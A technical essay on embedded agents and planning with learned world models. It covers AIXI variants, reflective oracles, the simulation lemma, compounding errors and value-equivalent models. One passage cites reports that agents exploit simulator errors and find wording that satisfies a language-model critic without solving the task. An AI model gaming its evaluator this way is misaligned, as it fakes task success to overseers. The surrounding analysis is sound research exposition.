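The same difficulty arises when an agent reasons by logical proof. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which takes the 5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more than taking the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. Suppose the agent found a proof that "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing". It would then take the 5, which would make the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all of this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement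 would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds a proof and takes the 5. As with the dogmatic prior, the agent never tries the better option and so never discovers its mistake.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Hutter's guarantees for the Bayesian mixture require the true environment to be among the candidates. If it isn't, one guarantee about prediction still applies. If the agent gives a candidate prior weight $w$, its total prediction loss exceeds that candidate's by at most $\log(1/w)$. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a bridge holds half the time, someone lifts the robot out after each fall, and the robot considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability that the bridge holds. Each crossing multiplies or divides the odds between these two candidates by 1.5, with equal chances. The robot therefore keeps moving between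 near-certainty in 0.4 and near-certainty in 0.6, although both are wrong.

Other agents make it hard to include the true environment even in theory. Suppose a courier robot and a thief robot both arrive at a fork where the two routes are equally good. The thief wins if they take the same route, and otherwise the courier wins. This game is called matching pennies. If each robot tries to predict the other by running its program, the courier simulates the thief simulating the courier, and so on without end.

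In game theory, a player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players with such priors repeat a known game forever, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

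Some small classes of strategies contain the best response to any mixture of their members. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers strategies for the repeated game that cooperate until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response to every mixture.

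AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. Its mixture contains only environments that a program can simulate, but no program can run AIXI, so a world with a second AIXI in it is not in the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's mixture doesn't help. If both agents extend their mixtures this way, their best policies change, and the new policies may be missing from the extended mixtures.

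### Reflective oracles and their price

An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. The question is whether machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. With $\lambda$ for the machine's output probabilities and $O$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes, the definition in the 2016 paper is

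$$\lambda(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad \lambda(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0.$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random, which allows it to avoid paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes less than half the time, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to always answer yes. If it answered yes more than half the time, it would have to always answer no. Both cases are contradictions, so the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time.

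The same device lets agents choose actions. To decide between the road and the bridge, an agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability $(V_{\text{road}} - V_{\text{bridge}} + 1)/2$, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. It asks whether this probability exceeds one half and takes the road if so. When the values are equal, either answer is correct. In a single round between the courier and the thief, the only consistent outcome is for both to choose at random with even odds. If the thief favoured the road, the courier would always take the bridge, and the thief would then do better at the bridge.

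Leike and colleagues proved that the class of environments computable with a given reflective oracle contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class itself, and environments inhabited by agents that act optimally for such a mixture. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but for at least one of these oracles, a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answers, although it can never determine how close they are.

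In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide one and show that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and repeat it forever.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example that fits the two robots. The thief cycles through road, road, bridge, while the courier always takes the road and loses two trips in three. The courier could win every time by avoiding the thief's next choice, but a dogmatic prior makes it expect zero reward forever if it leaves the road. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem, and the probability that each agent's policy is within any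 chosen margin of a best response goes to 1.

These results require all the agents to use the same oracle. An older impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young shows why this requirement matters. If small random amounts are added to the rewards, the two routes almost never have exactly equal values, so rational robots don't randomise. Each robot could then exploit the other if it learned to predict the other's choices. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary changes to the rewards, and that the oracle can influence the robots' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This takes a lot of coordination between robots built separately. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, though they think it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single agent.

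Reflective oracles also don't solve the problem of size, because the agents still have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless consider this an excellent approach to embedded agents, mainly because a program's guesses can converge to the behaviour of the resulting version of AIXI. Nobody has shown this for the original AIXI, except when it may choose actions that are only nearly optimal. Wyeth and Hutter see the unlimited computation as the main weakness, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would improve itself.

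### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by maximising over every future action. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which maximises only over the present action and predicts the rest. Alongside the mixture $\xi$ over environments, it keeps a second Bayesian mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following, and updates it on its own past actions. It then chooses

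$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward, in $\xi$, from taking $a$ after history $h$ and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the agent's predicted behaviour. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these improvements, the agent can build on them.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value in the mixture approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be in the class that $\zeta$ covers, which is another grain-of-truth condition. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall from optimal value is not much larger after actions it avoids than after those it takes.

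The second assumption excludes cases like the shortcut with two lanes, where the safe option gives 0.6 and driving into the open lane gives 1. Suppose Self-AIXI can see which lane is open when it gets there but gives itself only even odds of choosing it. It then values the shortcut at 0.5 and takes the safe option. If its experience elsewhere gives it no evidence about how it would behave at the lanes, it never learns that it would choose correctly. AIXI would take the shortcut at once, because it plans the later choice too.

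Later work has relaxed both assumptions. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds a small, constant rate of random exploration and proves that the agent's value eventually stays within a chosen margin of the optimum. The proof does not need the off-policy assumption, but it still requires a grain of truth. In the lanes example, exploration would occasionally take the robot down the shortcut, where it could observe itself making the good choice. As with other exploring agents, the guarantee does not protect the robot from a ditch it cannot get out of.

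Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two, which suggests that self-prediction can replace some planning in small problems. However, Self-AIXI is still not part of the environment it models. Its beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't learn anything about other agents from its own actions.

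### Predicting the agent and the world together

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to join the two sets of beliefs. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's universal prior to predict a single sequence containing both its own actions and the environment's responses. Its predictions can fail even when the environment just returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the predicted probability of the correct reward does not converge to 1.

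Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The standard prior also leaves some probability for the sequence stopping. If one rescales the predictions to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, develops joint prediction into a theory of several interacting agents. Its candidates are whole "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations and rewards. The agent's action $a$ after history $h$ therefore changes the weight of each universe $\lambda$:

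$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of universes. For this to make sense, the mixture must give every finite history a positive probability, which also prevents the division by zero described earlier. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, treating each action as evidence about the universe it is in. This is evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory, by contrast, doesn't let the agent's choice count as evidence about anything the choice doesn't cause.

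The difference matters when an agent meets a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that thinks its opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever it does itself, expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that is sure its copy will make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Cooperating has the higher expected reward if the chance that the copy makes the same choice is above 5/7.

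The same reasoning can mislead an agent about its environment. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely universes. In one the bridge is sound and the robot's program crosses with probability 0.9, and in the other the bridge is rotten and it crosses with probability 0.1. Given that it crosses, the bridge is 90 per cent likely to be sound, so crossing seems to be worth 8.1. This inference is correct if engineers do send bolder robots to sound bridges. If the correlation between crossing and a sound bridge exists only in the robot's prior, crossing is worth 4.5 and the robot should have taken the road.

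The paper proves that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

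To provide the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes and also constructs an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which it proves exists. This predictor can consistently model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its simplicity prior also gives more weight to universes whose agents are similar. If a robot's program takes 30 bits to describe, describing a universe with two copies takes those 30 bits plus a short instruction to repeat them, while describing a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 60. But these agents, too, can consider every computable universe, so the theory allows an agent to be part of its world but does not represent the agent as smaller than that world.

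### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took the limits of computation as their starting point in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Their standard, bounded optimality, compares the programs that a particular machine can run. For a machine $M$, a class of environments $E$ and a utility function $U$, the best program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), E, U),$$

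where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that run on $M$, and $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the behaviour that results from running $l$ on it. The world keeps moving while the program calculates, so slow calculation lowers the score. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists.

This changes what counts as a good world model. At the fork with even odds and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, a robot that follows the sensor averages 6.3. A detailed simulation of the bridge that always gave the right answer would be worth 7.2 if the robot could act on it at once, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the value falls to 6.48 if the simulation takes one step and to 5.83 if it takes two. The two-step simulation is therefore worse than the sensor, although it is more accurate. On a computer twice as fast, it would take one step and be better than the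 sensor. The best program might have no world model, if a table of learned values leads to better choices in the time available.

Small changes to the machine can change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian also defined an asymptotic version of bounded optimality. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program does on the original machine. They constructed such programs for tasks with deadlines, using mail sorting as an example.

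Bounded optimality deals with limited computation but not with the other problems of embedded agents. Someone must still choose the environments and their weights, and the definition assumes that the machine stays intact. The standard can also be hard to meet, because finding the best program can take far more computation than running it.

Demski and Garrabrant defend idealized models that no computer can run. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's model is intractable, and the theorist replying that its purpose is to explain something that also matters for programs one can run. AIXI has served this purpose. Veness and colleagues built a working agent by approximating it, and Catt and colleagues present Self-AIXI as a blueprint for agents that replace some of their planning with powerful sequence predictors, such as language models.

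Demski and Garrabrant add that this defence is limited because embedded agents face some different kinds of problems from AIXI. An ideal is a good guide when more computation brings a real agent closer to it, for example by letting the agent average over more candidate environments or look further ahead. But AIXI never has to decide when to stop thinking, so it doesn't help a designer decide how long a robot should simulate the bridge before moving.

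## Planning in a learned model and the cost of its errors

Outside board games, an agent nearly always plans with a model that is wrong somewhere. Some errors are harmless and others cause the agent to fail, and larger errors don't always do more harm.

### Putting the model in place of the environment

Xing and colleagues keep the form of their planning rule for a known universe and replace the parts an agent cannot observe. A belief state $\hat s_t$, which an encoder computes from the latest sensor readings, stands in for the true state, and the world model $f$ stands in for the transition probabilities. The agent simulates sequences of proposed actions $a'_t$ up to a chosen horizon $T'$. A critic scores the simulated outcomes against the goal, and the agent takes its real action from the plan with the best score. With a constant discount factor, the best plan is

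$$\arg\max_{a'_{t:T'-1}} \sum_{\hat s_{t+1:T'}} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{T'-1} \gamma^{k-t} r(\hat s_k) + \gamma^{T'-t}\, V_{\pi,f}(\hat s_{T'}) \right) \prod_{i=t}^{T'-1} p_f(\hat s_{i+1} \mid \hat s_i, a'_i).$$

This formula does not include the true environment $\mu$, which affects the plan only through the observations the agent receives and the data used to train the model. Suppose the bridge at the fork holds half the time, but the robot's model gives it a probability of 0.8. The simulated value of crossing is 7.2, so crossing is optimal under the model and the robot crosses. The true value of crossing is 4.5, which is 0.9 less than the value of taking the road.

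Unlike AIXI's mixture, a learned model is often a single estimate, and an agent that plans with one makes no allowance for being wrong.

Errors can enter the rule in other ways. The encoder may mistake a rotten bridge for a sound one. The agent calculates rewards from belief states, which may leave out whatever earns the reward. The value beyond the horizon, $V_{\pi,f}$, also comes from the model and may be wrong. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* that exact maximisation is intractable, so a practical planner only approximates the rule. The rule also keeps the single maximum outside the sums, so even with a perfect model the robot would pass up the shortcut with two lanes. Xing and colleagues treat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a special case in which the world model is known. Its model is the rules of Go,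 so only the search and the estimates of final value can go wrong.

### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's value in a model can be from its true value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a model with the same states and actions as the environment and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that the model has the rewards exactly right, and that for every state and action its transition probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. If a bridge holds with probability 0.8 and the model's estimate is 0.75, the errors are 0.05 for holding and 0.05 for breaking, so the distance is 0.1.

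Take any policy $\pi$, with value $V$ in the environment and $\hat V$ in the model. Let $p(s' \mid s)$ and $\hat p(s' \mid s)$ be the probabilities of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $\pi$. The present reward is the same in both, so it cancels in the Bellman equation for the difference:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s) - \hat p(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

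Let $D$ be the largest absolute difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The second sum is an average of such differences, so it is at most $D$. In the first sum, every $V(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bracketed errors add up to zero, so one can subtract the midpoint $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from every value without changing the sum. What remains of each value is at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, and the first sum is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Together,

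$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the model's rewards are also wrong, by up to $\varepsilon_R$ per step, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

The lemma concerns one policy in two environments. A planner needs to know how much it loses by following $\hat\pi$, the best policy in the model, in place of $\pi^*$, the best policy in the environment. This loss splits into three differences:

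$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The simulation lemma bounds each of the other two, so the loss is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, twice the lemma's bound. *CyberWorld* (2026), on world models for defending computer networks, applies this argument to a model whose total error is the sum of two parts.

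The bound depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a largest possible value of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is at most 99 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Part of this is slack in the proof, but an error of this size can cause a large loss. Suppose a robot can patrol either of two corridors and earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a permanent ditch. The first corridor is safe, but in the second the robot has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. The model puts the chance of falling at 0.5 per cent in both, so its L1 error is 0.01 in each. The corridors look equally good in the model, so the robot may well choose the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first corridor is worth 100 and the second about 50.3.

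Lobel and Parr found the tightest possible bound on the error in a policy's value. When the rewards are known, it is

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

The following figures are for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The two middle columns give twice each bound on the value error, and the last column gives the actual loss in the second corridor.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Loss bound, original lemma | Loss bound, Lobel and Parr | Loss in the second corridor |
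|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 66.2 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,666 | 909 |

In the last row, both bounds exceed the largest possible value and so guarantee nothing. Lobel and Parr proved that their bound on the value error is the best possible, but doubling it need not give the best possible bound on the loss. In their worst case, which is much like the corridors, a state gives a reward of 1 forever in the environment, but in the model it has a chance of $\varepsilon/2$ at each step of leading to a state that gives no reward. That chance works like extra discounting, which matters little to an agent that already discounts by 10 per cent a step but a great deal to one that discounts by 0.1 per cent.

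### How errors compound

The original lemma is loose because its proof adds newly misplaced probability to the error at every step, even in simulated futures that have already gone wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the resulting bound on the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions grows by 0.01 per step. After 200 steps the bound reaches 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions, and it keeps growing.

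Lobel and Parr track how much probability the two distributions share. If their L1 distance is $\varepsilon$ after one step, they share $1-\varepsilon/2$. Each further step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so after $t$ steps they share at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this lower bound is 95 per cent after 10 steps, 61 per cent after 100 and 37 per cent after 200, so a model with a small one-step error can be mostly wrong about what happens 200 steps ahead.

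L1 distance is a crude measure of error in predicting a robot's movements, because it counts a near miss as a complete error. If the model predicts that the robot will stop at one exact point and the robot stops a millimetre away, the predicted and true distributions share no probability. Lobel and Parr mention other work that accounts for how far apart the predicted and true states are, for environments where nearby states lead to nearby results.

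In such environments, the size of the prediction error depends heavily on whether the motion magnifies or shrinks errors. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 millimetre at every step, always in the same direction. If each step also multiplies the existing error by 1.1, as might happen to a robot balancing on a slope, the prediction is off by more than a metre after 50 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, as when a wall guides the robot back to its path, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres.

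A learned model can do worse than either calculation suggests, because both assume that its one-step errors stay within a limit everywhere. In practice, a model is most accurate in situations like those in its training data. If an early error moves the simulated robot into an unfamiliar state, the next prediction may be much less accurate.

Looking at the world again removes the accumulated error in the robot's position. Deng and colleagues point out that a plan that records the expected states also lets the agent check its progress and notice when an expectation fails. That is enough for a robot crossing a room, but at the bridge, the robot may not observe that its model is wrong until it has fallen into the ditch.

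### Plans that profit from the model's mistakes

A model's errors can harm planning even if the model overestimates plans as often as it underestimates them. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and that value may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimated it.

Suppose the robot knows that the road is worth 5.4. There are ten side tracks, each really worth 5. The model's estimates for the tracks have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 6.5 on average. At least one track looks better than the road 98.5 per cent of the time, so the robot almost always leaves the road and loses 0.4. With a thousand tracks, the highest estimate would be about 8.2 on average. A more thorough search makes the problem worse because it finds more of the model's overestimates.

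Training a policy in a model is a search of this kind. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that generative simulators can produce plausible but wrong transitions, which the policy then learns to exploit. It also describes a similar weakness in language-model critics, where an agent may find wording that satisfies the critic without solving the task. *World Models* (2026) lists methods that improve a policy by following gradients through a differentiable model. These methods will increase the predicted reward whether or not the prediction is correct.

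Ordinary tests of a model's accuracy can miss this, because they use policies that nobody has optimised against the model. They can still reveal errors that affect decisions. For example, *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot-control policies, each from the same 300 starting states, in both a standard simulator and a learned world model. The policies' success rates in the simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. The PrimeSim model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A publicly available video model, fine-tuned on the same family of tasks for comparison, had a mean error of 8.3 points.

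The comparison model's errors were largest for the best policies. The three strongest had true success rates of 79.0, 82.0 and 85.0 per cent, but the model estimated them at 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent, which put the best policy last of the three. Across all eight policies, its estimates had a high correlation with the true rates, at 0.91, but they don't help someone choose among the top three.

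One remedy is to look for the errors that matter and collect more data there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator together with a critic that searches for places where the simulator is inaccurate. In a demonstration, an agent has to cross a plane from left to right through a narrow passage, where a strong wind pushes it downwards. The first data come from a random policy and from starting points spread evenly over the plane. The critic identifies the passage as inaccurate, later rounds of training concentrate on it, and the final simulator reproduces the wind accurately. The average error over the whole plane could be small even if the simulator were badly wrong in the passage the agent has to go through.

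This approach requires data from the places the critic selects. In the paper's tests on five larger problems, the learner can sample the environment directly, but a robot can't collect data from a rotten bridge without risking a fall. The alternative is pessimism, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent, which judges each plan by the worst model it still considers plausible. An error that makes a plan look better than it is then raises the plan's score only if all those models share it.

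### Planning less far ahead

Since errors compound, an agent can sometimes do better by ignoring the distant future. Suppose the discount factor that defines the task is $\gamma$, but the agent plans with a smaller one, $\gamma'$. Ignoring later rewards costs at most the difference between the two largest possible values, and the simulation lemma now applies with $\gamma'$. The total loss is at most

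$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma'}\right) + \frac{\gamma'\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma')^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, planning with the true discount factor gives a loss bound of 99, while planning with $\gamma' = 0.98$ gives $50 + 24.5 = 74.5$. But much of this improvement comes from the looseness of the original lemma. With Lobel and Parr's bound, the best choice of $\gamma'$ reduces the bound on the loss only from 66.2 to 65.3.

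Typical errors give a better argument for a shorter horizon than the worst case does. Suppose option A is worth 1 more than option B over the next ten steps, and the two are equally good after that. The model's predictions for the later steps shift the comparison by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An agent that counts the later steps picks B 31 per cent of the time, while an agent that ignores them always picks A. But if B is worth 3 more than A over the later steps, the agent that ignores them is always wrong, and the agent that counts them is right 84 per cent of the time.

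Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained the benefit of a short planning horizon as protection against overfitting. An agent that considers only the next reward takes the action with the highest one, whatever its estimate of the dynamics. As it looks further ahead, more policies could be optimal under some estimate of the dynamics, so chance patterns in a small data set can more easily determine which one it follows. The best horizon therefore tends to lengthen as the agent collects more data. A short horizon suits a robot that earns frequent small rewards better than one whose only reward comes at the end of a long journey.

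### Models that are right where it matters

The simulation lemma treats all errors of the same size alike. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) instead defines a model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. By that standard, the size of an error at the fork is a poor guide to how much harm it does, because the robot only needs to know whether $p$ is above 0.6.

| True $p$ | Estimate | Error | Robot's choice | Loss |
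|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Bridge | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Road | 1.8 |
| 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 | Road | 0.09 |

The error in the first row is more than seven times the error in the last, but only the last causes a loss. The robot chooses wrongly only if 0.6 lies between the estimate and the true value, so its loss in this example is never more than nine times the error.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea of a model that is right where it matters precise. Their definition uses the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a policy $\pi$. Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ be the result of that calculation when a function $v$, which can assign any number to each state, takes the place of the policy's value. A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, with its own rewards and probabilities.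 The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from the model as from the environment.

This can leave much of the model unconstrained. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the dynamics consist of 10 million probabilities. If the rewards are known and the planner uses a single function $v$, the model only has to give the right average of $v$ over next states for each state and action, which is 10,000 conditions. It could predict the weather, the traffic and the colours of passing cars incorrectly, as long as these errors didn't change the averages.

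Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow. A model that is right for two functions is also right for all their weighted sums, so a new function adds conditions only if it isn't a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Similarly, one policy for each action can be enough to cover all policies. Grimm and colleagues proved that only a perfect model is right for all policies and all functions. In the example, 1,000 independent functions would be enough to fix every probability.

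Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Grimm and colleagues proved that this can miss an available value-equivalent model. Suppose an action takes the robot to a place worth 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the average is 5. One candidate model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Given enough data, maximum likelihood selects the first because its probabilities are closer to the truth, even though its average is 4 and the second model gives the correct average of 5.

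Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should therefore use it for a model that is useful for planning. In their view, this principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans in a learned model. MuZero's model is trained to predict the quantities its search uses rather than the next image or board position. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, mentions a related method, value-aware model learning, which trains a model to match the environment's Bellman update for the best action.

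A model built for one goal can fail at another. If the middle place in the example becomes worth 10, the action's true average rises to 6. The model with the better likelihood now gives 5, and the one that was exactly right before the change gives 9. Xing and colleagues want a world model to simulate all actionable possibilities, so that an agent can use what it has learned for new tasks. Grimm and colleagues' result implies that the more goals and policies such a model must work for, the less it can leave out.

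Value equivalence is also a stricter requirement than choosing the right action. If the robot estimates 0.65 for a bridge with $p = 0.8$, it still chooses correctly, but it values crossing at 5.85 instead of 7.2, so the model isn't value equivalent. With only two outcomes at the fork, 0.8 is the only estimate that gives the right value.

### Models an agent cannot tell apart

Someone who wants to test an unfamiliar agent in a simulated world can't know which policies the agent will follow or what it will value. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far one can simplify a simulation without the agent being able to notice, however intelligent it is. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat such convincing signals that the brain can't tell it has no body.

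Rosas and colleagues use the term "interface" for the set of probabilities $p(y_{0:t} \mid a_{0:t})$ of every sequence of outcomes $y$, given every sequence of actions $a$. An outcome can include an observation and a reward. The interface contains everything the agent can discover about its world, so two world models with the same interface are indistinguishable to the agent, and every policy has the same value in both. For example, a simulation that leaves out places a simple robot can't reach and details that never affect its sensors or rewards would test the robot as well as a simulation of the whole planet's quantum physics.

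A complete record of the past always works as a model because it determines the probabilities of whatever comes next, but it stores far more than necessary. Suppose a bridge holds with a fixed probability of either 0.8 or 0.3, and someone lifts the robot out after each fall. After ten attempts to cross, there are 1,024 possible records of successes and falls. The order doesn't affect the probabilities of later outcomes, so the model only needs to store the number of successes, which has 11 possible values.

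Merging all histories that lead to the same predictions produces a model called the ε-transducer. Rosas and colleagues proved that if an agent could calculate a model's state in real time, that model can be reduced to the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer therefore shows what an agent can learn from its interactions, and they recommend it to researchers who study how agents represent the world.

No single world model is best for saving memory, being easy to interpret and tracing bad outcomes to their causes. Rosas and colleagues describe a kind that can take less memory by using quasi-probabilities, numbers that follow some of the rules of probability but need not be probabilities. These models are harder to interpret because their states don't correspond to situations the world might be in. For tracing causes, they propose models that can run backwards as well as forwards in time.

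Unlike a value-equivalent model, an indistinguishable model has to get the colours of passing cars right if the robot can see them, even if no reward depends on them. But the tester doesn't need to know the robot's goals or policies. The interface must include every way the world can affect the agent. If water in the ditch can damage the robot's computer, as can happen with embedded agents, a simulation that supplies only observations and rewards is incomplete.

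### Adding a model to a policy that already works

Deng and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Critiques of World Models*, say that combining any baseline policy with a "reasonably accurate" world model gives a policy that is no worse than the baseline, and strictly better whenever the simulation finds an improvement.

They give no proof in that paper, which refers to a manuscript in preparation called *Critiques of agents*. *Critique of Agent Model*, which Deng posted in June 2026, seems to be the published version. Its abstract recommends simulated planning with a separately trained world model but does not mention the result.

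As stated, the claim is false for any ordinary meaning of "reasonably accurate". Suppose the baseline policy takes the road, the bridge holds with probability 0.58, and the model's estimate is 0.62. In simulation, crossing is worth 5.58 and the road 5.4, so the robot switches to the bridge, but crossing is actually worth only 5.22. A more accurate model would make such cases rarer and the losses smaller, but as long as it can err at all, some bridge will be close enough to the threshold for the error to lead to the wrong choice.

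The claim becomes true if the agent switches only when the predicted gain is large enough. Let $G$ be the true gain from switching, $\hat G$ the gain in the model, and $e$ a limit on how far apart they can be. If the agent switches only when $\hat G > e$, then

$$G \ge \hat G - e > 0,$$

so every switch is a real improvement. If the robot knows that its estimate of $p$ is within 0.05 of the truth, its estimate of the value of crossing is within 0.45. It should then cross only if crossing seems to be worth more than 5.85, which means an estimate above 0.65. In the example it would stay on the road.

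The simulation lemma gives a limit that always holds but is often too loose to be useful. Each of the two values can be off by the lemma's bound, so $e$ is twice that bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent could switch only if the predicted gain were more than 99 out of a possible 100.

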